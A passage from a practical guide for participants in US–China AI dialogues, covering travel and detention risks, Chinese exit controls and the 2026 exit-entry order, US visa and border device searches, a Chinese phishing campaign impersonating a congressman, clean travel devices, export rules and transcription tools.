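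The risk to a junior university scientist who has published work on model testing and has no government ties or family in China is probably at or below the low estimate. The high estimate is a better starting point for a naturalized American who was born in China, used to work at the Pentagon and now studies military AI. That person might reasonably attend only meetings in Geneva or Singapore.

### Does an official invitation protect a visitor?

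An invitation gives no legal protection. Min Zin and Iwatani both had invitations from Chinese institutions, and two universities had given Chen a platform before his arrest. Min Zin's earlier trips without trouble did not protect him either.

These cases show only that an invitation does not fully protect a visitor, not that invitations are dangerous. Almost every foreign academic who goes to China to speak at a meeting has an invitation, so almost every academic arrested at a meeting will have one too.

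The State Department official who announced Min Zin's designation said that other scholars now feared "entrapment", meaning that the security services might use an invitation to lure someone into the country. Officers were certainly ready for Min Zin when he landed, but they did not need the host's help, since airlines and visa offices give the authorities passengers' names in advance. It is at least as likely that the academics who invited him knew nothing. Conference organisers and investigators work for different parts of the state, and the investigators have no duty to warn the hosts.

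An invitation can still help politically, depending on who issued it. If a ministry has approved a dialogue and a leading university has promised its guests a safe visit, an arrest would embarrass both and probably end the dialogue, so someone in Beijing would have a reason to object. A provincial institute holding a single workshop has much less influence, particularly over a case that interests the central authorities. Participants should therefore ask which ministry has approved the meeting and whether it has seen the full list of names. Anyone whose name the host is reluctant to submit should not go.

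## What do Chinese participants risk at home and in the United States?

Most Chinese participants need permission to attend a dialogue abroad, and they must account for the trip when they return. The most common penalty is probably being refused permission for the next trip. Prosecution under the secrecy and technology-export laws is much rarer but much worse. The government has reportedly started to decide whether some staff of leading AI companies may travel. A Chinese delegate traveling to the United States is more likely to be refused a visa or questioned for a few hours than to be arrested.

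### How a professor gets permission

Chinese state universities treat a conference abroad as an official mission. *中国因公出国管理体制及因公护照介绍(2014)* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017) describes four controls on such trips. One authority approves the purpose of the trip, and another checks the traveller's criminal record, work and character. The traveller then receives an official passport, separate from any private one. After the trip, the employer or a higher body takes back the official passport and keeps it.

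The approval step is called foreign affairs *shenpi*, which means "review and approve". According to Eric Siyi Zhang's *Chinese governance of International Academic Exchanges* (2022), the education ministry let 75 leading universities approve many of these trips themselves in 2019, but some of the Chinese scholars he cites doubted that the promised loosening had happened. Zhang argues that foreigners misread some of the tightening since 2019, because part of it came from the anti-corruption campaign and was not meant to discourage academic contact.

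Nankai University's *南开大学因公出国（境）管理办法* (2024), the travel rules of a large state university in Tianjin, show what one short trip involves.

| Stage | What Nankai requires |
|---|---|
| At least 45 days before | An application, after a briefing and signed undertakings |
| Before approval | A notice, posted for five working days, with names, itinerary, host and funding |
| Approval | Consent from the department, its Communist Party committee and a university leader |
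| During the trip | No unapproved countries or cities, and no leaving the group without permission |
| Within 7 days of return | Surrender of the official passport |
| Within 30 days of return | A posted trip report and an interview, with a written record |

Other universities' rules differ, but several of these would affect a dialogue anywhere. A Chinese delegate who turns down a private walk with an American may just be following the rule about staying with the group. Nankai exempts confidential matters from the public notice and report, but if a closed meeting in Geneva doesn't qualify, a professor's attendance may be posted on a noticeboard in Tianjin before the meeting starts.

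Trips that involve sensitive subjects go to a higher authority, and military AI would almost certainly count as a sensitive subject. Nankai also gives extra scrutiny to hosts with a "special or complex background". It does not accept invitations from overseas Chinese or from foreign organizations based in China. It might therefore reject an invitation that a Chinese-American professor signs personally, so it is safer for the professor's university to issue the invitation.

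Administrators have reason to refuse trips, because they may have to explain why they approved one that goes wrong but are unlikely to be blamed for blocking a useful one. The University of Shanghai for Science and Technology's 2025 travel rules hold whoever sends, approves or checks a traveller responsible, though they also promise to support academics who take part in international exchanges.

Similar controls apply inside China. Institutions commonly expect staff to report meetings with foreign visitors, and some want a second colleague in the room.

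### Online meetings need approval too

Chinese academics who join a dialogue by video do not need a passport or visa, but they usually still need their university's approval. China's education ministry has required academics to get university approval for overseas trips and collaborations since 2016, and universities began applying this rule to foreign-hosted online events in September 2020, according to the NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2022).

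Peking University announced its version that August. Staff and students had to apply 15 days ahead with the agenda, their own role, and a list of all organizers and participants, according to the Washington Examiner's *China cracks down on foreign-hosted online conferences*. Human Rights in China (HRIC), a New York group, objected that the notice's vague secrecy requirement raised doubts about whether they could share analysis based on the university's own databases. But scholars in mainland China told Times Higher Education that the rules were no major change from existing practice (*Elite Chinese institution puts limits on joining foreign webinars*, 2020).

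Universities did little to enforce the online rules until March 2022, when the Association for Asian Studies, an American scholarly body, held its annual conference. Security officers and education officials stopped at least five scholars in China from joining by Zoom, according to GPB's *China tightens restrictions and bars scholars from international conferences*. Police questioned one scholar at home for hours after he presented a paper. NPR read the paper and found no sensitive topics in it, according to The China Project's *Chinese government pressures scholars to withdraw from online panels at international conference*.

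AI safety scholars may have an easier time than scholars of Asian studies, which covers subjects such as Tibet and Taiwan, particularly now that the two governments hold official talks on AI safety. But the case shows that officials can ignore a rule for more than a year and then suddenly enforce it. Organizers of an online session should send the agenda and participants' names at least a month ahead. They should also tell the other participants that their names may go to a Chinese university's administrators or party office.

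### Travel by AI company staff

China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, some professors and executives of state companies, while employees of private technology companies mostly travelled as they liked. That had begun to change by early 2025, when The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. The authorities did not ban such trips, but anyone who went was supposed to report the plan beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had met. The authorities reportedly feared that travellers would reveal secrets, or that the United States would detain an executive as a bargaining chip, much as Americans fear being detained in China.

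On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that government agencies had told some founders, executives and researchers at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed approval before any trip abroad. The agencies chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank, so a young engineer could be on the list while a vice-president was not. This was stricter than the existing requirement for some private-sector engineers, who had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily have to wait for an answer.

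On 28 September, within days of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval to leave China, even for short trips. According to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026), the rule was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether it covered every restricted person's family. Officials reportedly plan to add more people over time. A likely purpose of the family rule is to make it harder for executives to leave for good.

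All three reports rest on anonymous sources. China's industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's questions in May. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) and other articles repeated the May report without adding independent confirmation. The reports are detailed and consistent with each other, so the approval system probably exists, but nobody outside the government knows whether it covers fifty people or several thousand.

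Its legal basis is also unclear. The State Secrets Law requires people whose jobs give them access to state secrets to get approval before they go abroad, and some AI researchers may fall into that group. For others, the requirement may be an instruction that their employer passes on. Song and Guan, in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (2026), distinguish an employer's internal approval from a formal exit ban, which border officers can enforce only after a competent authority has imposed it. On that reading, an engineer who left without the company's consent might be allowed through border control but lose their job.

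### How much Manus had to do with it

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The company began in Beijing and moved to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying the company for about $2 billion. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Financial Times, which broke the story, relied on three unnamed people.

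On 27 April the commission prohibited the purchase in a one-line public statement that gave no reasons, according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta said the deal had complied with the law. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that Manus was operating independently again under its founders by early September. It is unclear whether both men are now free to travel.

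The blocked sale more likely strengthened an existing policy than triggered the travel restrictions. Officials were telling AI founders to stay away from the United States months before Meta announced the deal. Bloomberg's report on Alibaba and DeepSeek came a month after the sale was blocked, but its sources said the restrictions were not necessarily linked to Manus.

The Manus case also shows that living abroad gives only limited protection. Xiao and Ji were based in Singapore and ran a Singaporean company, but they could not leave China after answering a summons to Beijing. A Chinese researcher who works in London can attend a dialogue there without an exit approval, but officials who dislike what was said can take action on the researcher's next visit to China.

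### State Council Order No. 841

Premier Li Qiang signed a new regulation on exit and entry in July 2026, which took effect on 15 September. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) mainly covered safety warnings for tourists and mentioned only that the order "refines restrictive measures". Those measures are in Article 4, which gives three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving the country. The table uses the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

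| Ground | Who decides | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty |
| Unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A central government department, or the home province once an embassy or another body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after return |
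| Breaking export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another central department | No limit stated |

The third ground targets people like AI engineers, but the second may matter more to someone who speaks at a dialogue in Geneva. HRIC (2026) objected that a ban for conduct abroad involves "no court, no charges, no defense, and no verdict", and asked whether giving an interview or attending a rally could count. Someone barred on this ground learns of it only after returning home, because the decision is made after they return.

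#### What "may endanger" adds

Critics of the third ground worry mainly that officials need only find that a violation "may endanger" security. *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* (Pandey, 2026) reports that analysts quoted after the order took effect were concerned about its broad scope. Song and Guan offer a narrower reading, in which the person must have broken a rule and also pose a possible danger, so officials may not stop someone merely for working in AI or for a particular company.

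The lawyers are right about the wording, but it protects people less than it seems to. For the technology ground, the article does not require a conviction or an earlier penalty, so the same department could find the violation and impose the ban. The rules a person might have broken are also vague, as the technology-export catalogue shows. Officials can also keep an engineer in China without using the new order, as they could before September 2026. Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, which remains in force, lets central departments stop any citizen whose departure "may endanger" national security or interests, even if the person has broken no rule.

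CMS expects the order to make Chinese companies more cautious about technology exports because it gives travel restrictions an explicit legal basis. Company lawyers who have read Article 4 may well be just as cautious about dialogues.

#### Notice, appeals and the official assurance

Under Article 6, the authority that imposes a ban must give the person written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge it. Song and Guan understand the article to require notice before the ban takes effect, but the text does not specify that timing. It also lets the authority withhold notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A suspected leak of AI technology would easily fit this exception, so the people most likely to face such a ban may still first learn of it at passport control.

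The rules alarmed many people in China. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that Miles Zheng, a Beijing resident, said he had felt no panic until his social media filled with warnings about 15 September. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, replied that the measures were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activity and would not affect citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

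That assurance is probably true for nearly everyone who leaves China. It is less comforting to a researcher with unpublished knowledge of a leading model, because officials decide whether discussing it was legitimate. No public report up to early December appears to identify anyone barred from leaving on the technology ground. But the order had been in force for less than three months, and the authorities can keep a ban secret even from the person banned.

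#### False reasons for a trip

Article 3 requires travellers to give true reasons for leaving or entering China, and immigration officers can ask for documents and electronic data to check them. If a Chinese professor cannot get leave for a dialogue and says the trip is a holiday, officers can stop the professor from leaving China. The university can separately punish the professor for the trip. Whoever writes an invitation letter is responsible for its truth, so organizers should not describe a dialogue on military AI as a general technology seminar to help a guest get approval.

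Article 5 sets a similar rule for foreigners, who can be refused entry for one to five years if they make a false statement in a Chinese visa application or at the border. An American who enters as a tourist and then speaks at a closed meeting in Beijing takes this risk for no benefit. Immigration officers also enforce entry bans on foreigners whom China has sanctioned.

### Getting into the United States

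A Chinese delegate needs a US visa as well as permission to leave China. A consular officer can refuse the visa because the applicant might stay in the United States or might export sensitive technology. American courts rarely review such refusals. Some applicants are never refused but miss the meeting because their security checks take weeks or months.

A visa refusal can also lead a participant's own university to block later travel. Nankai does not send staff on official trips to a country that has refused them a visa on a private application, so a professor who was refused a visa for a family holiday in California could be unable to attend a later dialogue there.

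President Trump's Proclamation 10043, which took effect in June 2020, bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas. It applies to people who have studied at, worked for or received money from an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of using civilian research for military purposes. The US government did not publish a list of these institutions. By September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. President Biden later kept the proclamation in place.

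The proclamation does not cover the business-visitor visa that most conference guests use. It is a bigger obstacle to follow-up work, such as a six-month research stay at an American university. A degree from a university with defence ties can be enough to block such a stay, even if the applicant now works on civilian chatbot safety.

American policy on Chinese visitors can also change quickly. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party ties or in critical fields. Within weeks Trump said Chinese students were welcome. Many senior Chinese academics belong to the party, so applying Rubio's policy to conference guests would exclude a large share of any Chinese delegation.

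#### At the airport

A US visa lets the holder ask to enter, and border officers decide whether to admit them. Officers can question a visitor for hours, generally without a right to a lawyer, and can search a phone or laptop. If they think someone should not enter, they may let the person withdraw the request and fly home, or they may order a removal, which usually bars the person from returning for five years.

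In January 2024 China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, complained that border officers were turning away dozens of Chinese citizens a month, including students with valid visas, some after eight hours of questioning. American officials replied that about 99.9% of Chinese students with visas had no such trouble. The two claims are roughly compatible. If officers turned away 40 students a month, the yearly total of 480 would be about 0.17% of the nearly 290,000 Chinese students then in the country, compared with the 0.1% implied by the American figure. Neither side published enough data to check the figures, and nobody has a separate figure for academics who come to policy meetings.

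A risk of 1 in 600 is far higher than the middle estimate of 1 in 10,000 that an American will be detained on a professional trip to China. But the harm is usually much smaller, since the traveller loses a trip and perhaps five years of access, while Youlin Chen has lost more than two years of his life.

In 2020 US prosecutors charged several visiting Chinese scientists, including the cancer researcher Tang Juan at the University of California, Davis, with hiding military ties on their visa forms. In July 2021 the Justice Department dropped the charges against Tang and four others, some of whom had spent months in custody or under restrictions. A delegate who has worked at a military hospital or university should therefore get advice before answering the visa form's question about military service.

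#### The FBI and visiting scholars

Around 2018 the FBI began to focus on Chinese scholars of international relations, the kind of people who attend Track II dialogues. The New York Times reported in April 2019 that the United States had cancelled or put under review the visas of as many as 30 Chinese professors and heads of institutes over the previous year. The number came from Chinese academics and their American colleagues.

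Zhu Feng, an international relations professor at Nanjing University, lost his visa when FBI agents stopped him at Los Angeles airport in January 2018. Wu Baiyi, who directed the institute of American studies at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, lost his visa a year later. He had come for an event at the Carter Center in Atlanta, and FBI agents interviewed him during the trip.

The FBI suspected that some of these scholars were helping Chinese intelligence. The suspicion had some basis, given how the MSS uses academics, but the government did not publish evidence against Zhu or Wu. The government also removed people whose job was to explain American thinking to Beijing. It is unclear how often agents approach dialogue participants today.

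An FBI interview can hurt a scholar even if it ends politely, because the scholar then has to decide whether to mention it in the trip report filed at home.

Meeting in a third country reduces these risks but does not remove them. Participants who meet in Geneva avoid American visas and border officers, but Switzerland has an extradition treaty with the United States. So do Canada, where police arrested Meng Wanzhou, and Belgium, where police arrested Xu Yanjun. A university professor has little reason to worry about extradition, but a manager at a company under investigation for evading US chip controls should ask a lawyer before flying anywhere.

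### Who can still come

Chinese approval rules and American visa rules exclude different people, and together they make some guests very hard to invite. The table lists the most practical arrangements for each group, though none is certain to work.

| Chinese participant | Main obstacle | Most practical arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Professor with published work on AI safety | Slow approval, especially for a sensitive agenda | An institutional invitation three months ahead |
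| Professor with military or classified projects | Secrecy rules at home and US visa checks | A meeting in China |
| Founder or senior researcher at a leading lab | Government approval, possibly for family trips too | A meeting in China, or a policy colleague sent abroad |
| Chinese researcher who lives outside China | Possible consequences on the next visit home | A third country, with no public list of names |

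Officials are most likely to approve senior academics whom they already trust and who know how to keep to an agreed position. These academics can carry a message to Beijing, but they may not know why a particular model failed a safety test. The reported travel restrictions cover the engineers who do know. This makes it harder to bring AI companies into the digital economy dialogue, as its participants want to do.

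Organizers can respond by holding more meetings in Beijing or Shanghai, where Chinese engineers need no exit approval. But this moves the physical risk to the American delegates. A DeepSeek researcher who cannot leave China and a retired US official who should not travel there may be unable to meet safely in person.

Chinese officials sometimes try to influence guest lists outside China too. Yang Fenggang, a sociologist of religion at Purdue University, was due to speak at a US Catholic China Association conference in Houston in the summer of 2026. According to HRIC, the association's board chair told him that two Chinese officials had approached the chair in Shanghai and demanded Yang's removal from the agenda. The association withdrew his invitation shortly before the event. Religion is a more sensitive subject in China than AI safety, and the account comes from Yang. Still, an organizer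 who often travels to China may face similar pressure over a speaker.

### When a foreigner talks too much

Suppose an American returns from a dialogue and tells a journalist that "a Chinese lab scientist" admitted his company had skipped a safety test. This probably breaks the Chatham House Rule only if the description identifies the speaker, and at worst the American may not be invited back. If only one Chinese lab sent a scientist, officials in Beijing can identify him within minutes.

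They can then compare the article with the scientist's trip report, and an omission that would otherwise have gone unnoticed becomes evidence of concealment. The scientist could be refused another trip or, in more serious cases, be investigated for supplying intelligence to foreigners or placed under an exit ban for conduct abroad. The manager who approved the trip may also be in trouble, and is likely to refuse the next applicant.

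Even a favorable remark can cause harm. If an American praises a Chinese professor online for speaking "more frankly than the official line", the professor may have to explain how their comments departed from that line. A photograph of the two at dinner could show that the professor left the group without permission.

Foreign disclosures about Chinese AI companies have already drawn official attention. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent millions of requests to its Claude models, some containing their own users' names and email addresses. China's internet regulator then began checking whether the two companies had leaked confidential data and summoned the heads of several leading labs, according to the summary of Gizmodo's reporting in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). Anthropic had good reason to publish its accusation,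 but a dialogue participant could start a similar inquiry unintentionally by mentioning such a fact, and the employee who supplied it would be much easier to punish than a company.

Foreign participants should therefore ask Chinese colleagues before quoting, photographing or thanking them in public, and accept a refusal without asking for reasons. They should ask privately and early, because a Chinese delegate who has to refuse in front of colleagues draws attention to the remark he or she does not want quoted.

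## Which devices and channels are safe to use?

The safest device to bring to a dialogue is one whose contents would harm nobody if an official read them all. Officers in the United States, mainland China and Hong Kong can search phones and laptops. A traveller who refuses to unlock one may have it confiscated or be unable to continue the trip, and in a Hong Kong national security case may go to prison. Encryption protects a locked phone only until the owner enters the password, so leaving sensitive data at home protects participants more than installing security apps.

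### Searches at the American border

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) made a record 55,318 device searches in the year to September 2025, as Oliver reported in *U.S. border agents searching electronic devices is way up* (2026). It made 52,081 in the next nine months, 32% more than in the same period a year earlier, according to anoni.net's *US border device search figures and the unlock decision before travel* (2026).

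That is still a small share of travellers. CBP handled more than 419 million people in the 2025 fiscal year and sent about 3% of them for a second inspection, according to Steptoe's *Navigating US Border Searches of Electronic Devices*, a guide for Chinese companies. It therefore searched the devices of about 1 in 7,600 travellers, or about 1 in 230 of those sent for a second inspection if all the searches took place there. A Chinese AI researcher probably faces a higher risk than average. About 78% of the people searched in 2024 were not US citizens, according to CP24's *Electronic device searches by U.S. border officials are on the rise* (2025), and officers can pick out someone whose name matches a person of interest in a government database. They can also search travellers who are leaving the US (EB-5 Insights, *CBP Electronic Device Searches at the Border*, 2026), when a delegate's laptop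 may be full of meeting notes.

A CBP directive in force since January 2026 distinguishes two kinds of device search. In a basic search, an officer looks through the device by hand and needs no suspicion. In an advanced search, an officer connects equipment to copy or analyse the contents, which requires a supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion of a crime or a national security concern. Officers may not deliberately use the device to read data stored only online, and normally put it in flight mode first. But many email and messaging apps keep recent messages on the phone, where officers can read them.

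According to anoni.net, CBP does not turn away US citizens merely because it cannot inspect a device, though it may keep the device, usually for up to five days. When deciding whether to admit a foreign visitor, it can count a refusal to unlock a device against them. A Chinese professor who declines to unlock a phone in San Francisco may be denied entry.

Courts disagree about how much suspicion the Constitution requires for phone searches at the border. In September 2026 the federal appeals court that covers New York held that officers could search a phone by hand without a warrant or any suspicion. Laperruque (2026), in *Circuit Court Ruling on Border Searches Deals Serious Blow to Privacy Rights*, objected that phones pose little risk of smuggling but hold a great deal of private information. Courts are more divided over forensic searches, for which some require reasonable suspicion and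 at least one does not. In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), George Anibowei, whose phone border agents searched, asked the Supreme Court in August to require a warrant. Until the Supreme Court settles the matter, travellers should assume an officer may search their phones.

### Searches in mainland China

The MSS has had detailed rules on inspecting devices since July 2024. According to a translation and commentary by CISTEC (2024), a Japanese centre on trade controls, officers need approval from the head of a state security office at city level or above. They normally also need a written notice, but in an emergency they can show their identity card and inspect a device on the spot if they have that approval. The device's holder or a witness must be present. Officers can tell the holder to bring the device to a place the officers choose, and can seize it if they find signs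 of an offence. Anyone with a duty to help who still refuses after a warning can be penalised on the spot.

China's rules let MSS officers inspect the devices only of people and organizations connected with counter-espionage work, not those of ordinary travellers. The ministry said so when it dismissed as absurd foreign media warnings that China would check every visitor's phone. On paper, these rules are stricter than CBP's, which let an officer browse a phone for no reason. But the MSS can inspect a device anywhere in China, not just at the border, and its own officials decide who is connected with a case. They could easily include a foreigner who attends a closed meeting about military AI.

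Actual practice is harder to establish. Radio Free Asia's *New rules let China's state security police check people's devices* relayed accounts from frequent travellers that border police were spot-checking phones before the rules took effect. The accounts were anecdotal, and the broadcaster receives US government funding. China appears to publish no count of searches to compare with CBP's. The U.S. State Department warns that Chinese security personnel may also search a computer in a hotel room without the owner's consent, and the owner might never find out.

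Ordinary Chinese police follow separate rules, which the Ministry of Public Security proposed to replace in 2026. Under the draft police rules on electronic evidence (2026), officers with an open case would first ask the holder for a password. If the holder refused, the officers could, with approval from the head of a county-level police office, take steps to obtain it. They could also recover deleted files and use a suspect's password to download data from servers abroad. It is unclear whether the draft has taken effect, but it shows why deleting a sensitive file or moving it to an online account may not protect it.

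### Passwords in Hong Kong

On 23 March 2026 Hong Kong made it a crime to refuse to give police a password in a national security investigation. According to the Hong Kong Department of Justice's *2026 Implementation Rules for Amending the Implementation Rules for Article 43* (2026), the duty covers suspects and anyone else whom police reasonably believe to own, use or know the password to a device. Refusing without a reasonable excuse carries up to a year in prison and a fine of HK$100,000, and giving false information carries up to three years. People cannot refuse on the ground that they might incriminate themselves. Courts generally cannot use the act of handing over the password as evidence against them, but can use whatever police find on the device.

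The power extends to material that police can reach through the device, so an empty phone offers little protection if its owner is logged in to a work account. The US consulate warned that the change also applies to transit passengers, according to OSAC's *Security Alert* (2026). A delegate who flies to Beijing through Hong Kong should prepare the same device for both places.

The consulate's alert made the rule sound broader than it is by not mentioning that it applies only in national security cases. The Hong Kong government's reply, *Govt rejects biased smear* (2026), was also incomplete. It said police must get a magistrate's warrant before they can demand a password, but the Department of Justice's own paper says they can search a device without a warrant where getting one would not be reasonably practicable.

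### What a phone gives up once it is open

Chinese police have a tool called Massistant that copies data from phones they have seized. It collects text messages, photographs, contacts, audio and location records, according to Lookout (2025), an American mobile-security company. It can also collect messages from Signal, an app with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. This doesn't require breaking the encryption, because Signal has to show messages to the phone's owner, and anyone who controls the unlocked phone can read them too.

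Massistant works with software on an officer's computer and needs physical access to the phone. ChinaAid's *A U.S. cybersecurity firm reports that Chinese authorities are using a tool* (2025) says the phone must also be unlocked, but Lookout does not mention this condition. The program is designed to delete itself when the officer unplugs the phone, but some people have found it still installed. Lookout's samples are for Android phones and date from 2019 to early 2023, so newer versions may do more.

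Lookout found no sign that Massistant can send out data after the officer unplugs the phone, but it says researchers have found other hidden monitoring software on some phones that the authorities confiscated and returned. Lookout does not say how many cases there were, and it sells protection against such tools. Even so, nobody should keep using a phone that officers took out of sight, because the price of a replacement is small compared with a colleague's safety.

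American officers use extraction tools too. Once a phone is unlocked, they can read it by hand or connect it to one of these tools for a full analysis, as EFF's *Forensic extraction tools* explains. Switching a phone off before the border makes copying harder because the phone returns to its most strongly encrypted state, but this doesn't help if the owner then unlocks it on request.

### A congressman asks for comments

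Hackers can target participants even when they are not traveling. In July and August 2025, a group that the security company Proofpoint calls TA415 sent fake emails to American government bodies, think tanks and universities. Most of the targets specialized in US–China relations, trade or economic policy, according to Proofpoint's *Going Underground*. Law firms, business groups and at least one foreign government also received such emails, according to Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025).

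The first emails appeared to come from the US–China Business Council and invited the target to a closed-door briefing. Later ones appeared to come from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and asked for comments on a draft sanctions law. One sender's address contained "mail.house.gov" but belonged to a commercial email provider.

The emails linked to a password-protected folder. When the victim opened the supposed document, a damaged PDF appeared while a script ran in the background. The script set up a remote connection through Visual Studio Code, a legitimate Microsoft programming tool, and sent the hackers the code they needed to use it. They could then read files and run commands on the victim's computer. Because the software and online services were genuine, the traffic looked much like ordinary work.

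Proofpoint thinks the hackers mainly wanted to know where US–China economic relations were heading, which dialogue participants discuss in their emails. It attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group that the US government says works as a private contractor in Chengdu. Some of the group's members have reportedly claimed links to the MSS. Proofpoint did not say how many people opened the files.

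Desai, Mariotti and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chinese Cyber Actors Impersonate House Committee Chair* that the campaign's strength was its credibility more than its technology. Experts do get asked to comment on draft bills, and most dialogues begin with an emailed invitation to a closed meeting. The best defence is to check through a second channel, such as by calling the organization on a number from its website or an earlier meeting. A call takes five minutes and stops most impersonation, but it cannot reveal whether a genuine host has other motives, as in the case of David Zheng, who was invited by a real university in Nanjing.

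### Preparing a clean device

A clean device limits what officers or thieves can take to what the traveller chose to bring. Many American universities lend their staff clean laptops for trips to China. The US counter-intelligence centre has long advised travellers to leave behind any device they can do without.

The device needs up-to-date software, a long password and a new account that is not linked to the owner's usual cloud storage. It should hold the agenda, travel bookings, published papers and the contacts needed for the trip, but not work email, the password manager or old chat groups. The contact list needs as much care as the documents, because it may name Chinese colleagues who have nothing to do with the meeting.

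Deleting old messages from an everyday phone is cheaper than using a clean phone but much less reliable. Copies may survive in a backup, in a linked laptop app or in the phone's memory, and people tend to forget one of their accounts. A clean phone avoids that problem, though it still reveals its location to the mobile network and records whatever the owner does with it during the trip. It costs a few hundred dollars and takes an evening to set up. Travellers may be unable to reach their bank because the security codes go to the phone at home, so before leaving they should test every login they will need.

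#### When a clean phone looks suspicious

An empty phone can make an officer wonder what its owner has removed. The traveller can reduce this risk by using the phone normally for a few days and keeping the invitation, hotel booking and some ordinary messages on it. A short letter from the employer saying that it issues travel devices to all staff also helps. If an officer asks, the traveller should give the true explanation and not invent a history for the phone, because a lie to an officer may be a crime and is harder to explain than an empty phone.

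Refusing to unlock a device may also make an officer think the owner has something to hide, even if the owner is protecting a colleague or simply objects to the search. Participants should decide before the trip whether they would unlock each device, and leave at home any they would refuse to unlock. A company lawyer or a doctor who must carry confidential files needs advice from their employer first.

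### The laptop is also an export

Under the EAR, carrying a laptop out of the United States counts as exporting the machine, its software and any controlled technology in its files, even if nobody else sees them. An ordinary laptop with standard software usually needs no licence for China. Unusual equipment or controlled files may need a licence unless one of two exceptions applies.

The temporary-export exception (TMP) suits an employer-owned laptop. It covers the usual tools of a person's trade if the traveller brings them back within a year and keeps them under "effective control", which means in their possession or somewhere secure such as a hotel safe. It can also cover technology in the traveller's files, provided that only the traveller or an authorized colleague can use it and they protect it, for example with encryption. The baggage exception (BAG) suits the traveller's own laptop,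 taken for personal or professional use.

Neither exception lets the traveller show controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, and neither covers weapons data under the ITAR. BIS also blocks most licence exceptions for advanced chips and related technology going to China, so an engineer who works on such chips should leave files about them at home.

The EAR do not count carrying unclassified technology abroad as an export if it stays encrypted from end to end to a set standard and the traveller does not intentionally store it in certain countries, including China. An encrypted file that a scientist may take to Switzerland without a licence could therefore still need one to be taken to Beijing.

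If officers seize a laptop that holds controlled files, the traveller no longer has effective control of it and should tell the employer's export lawyer as soon as it is safe. Carrying a laptop with no controlled files on it is much simpler.

### Networks, phones and notes at the meeting

Chinese internet and mobile companies must give the security services access to their data and networks on demand, according to the State Department. Encryption hides the contents of most websites and emails from the network, but not which services a person uses. None of the measures in the table can keep a conversation private from a host who is determined to listen.

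| Measure | What it stops | What it does not stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile data instead of hotel or conference Wi-Fi | Interference by the hotel or other guests | Monitoring by the mobile network | Roaming charges |
| Chinese apps on the travel phone only | Access to files and contacts on the everyday phone | Official access to messages in those apps | Carrying a second phone |
| Keeping the laptop with you | Secret copying in the hotel room | A formal search | Taking it to dinner |
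| Phones outside the meeting room | Recording by a hacked phone | Microphones in the room | Delays in urgent calls |
| Paper notes | Hacking from a distance | Theft, photography or seizure | Slower writing and searching |

A VPN sends internet traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere. The State Department says that using one is illegal in China in most cases and can lead to confiscation of the device, a fine or detention. An American SIM card is usually a safer way to reach a blocked website, because roaming services generally route data through the home network. Participants who need a VPN for work should ask whether their employer has a connection that Chinese law permits.

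Chinese apps are hard to avoid altogether, since some shops and taxis accept payment only through WeChat or Alipay. The State Department advises people to assume that Chinese security services can read messages in Chinese apps even when the user is in the United States. Uninstalling WeChat after a trip won't remove messages already on the company's servers.

Leaving phones outside the room creates a new risk if they are unattended. Each delegation can lock its own phones in a case or choose someone to watch them. Smartwatches and earbuds also have microphones, so they should be left outside too.

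People who take notes on paper should record the arguments but not who made them. A page with a Chinese professor's name next to a frank remark could do more harm than most emails. Notes about what the other side wants should also be clearly labelled as the other side's views, since prosecutors used an email Gang Chen had sent himself against him.

### Who else hears an AI transcription tool?

Most online transcription and translation tools send speech to a company's server, which turns it into text and may keep both the audio and the text. One participant's phone can create a searchable record of a meeting at which everyone promised discretion. The transcript may label each speaker, which defeats the purpose of the Chatham House Rule. American investigators and Chinese authorities could each demand the transcript from their own country's providers.

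Using such a tool can also break the law. If a speaker describes controlled technology, the service may send those details to a server or an employee in another country. The EAR's exclusion for encrypted data doesn't help, because the provider has to decrypt the speech to transcribe it. A Chinese participant could likewise break China's data and secrecy laws if an American company's server stores unpublished information from a ministry.

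Some speech-recognition programs run entirely on a laptop with its internet connection switched off. This avoids leaving a copy on a server, but the programs still leave a file that someone can steal or seize, and they may make more mistakes with technical terms. A human interpreter leaves no recording, though interpreters cost more and a Chinese interpreter may have to report on the meeting. For a closed session, the safest arrangement is an interpreter, no recording and a short summary that both sides approve.

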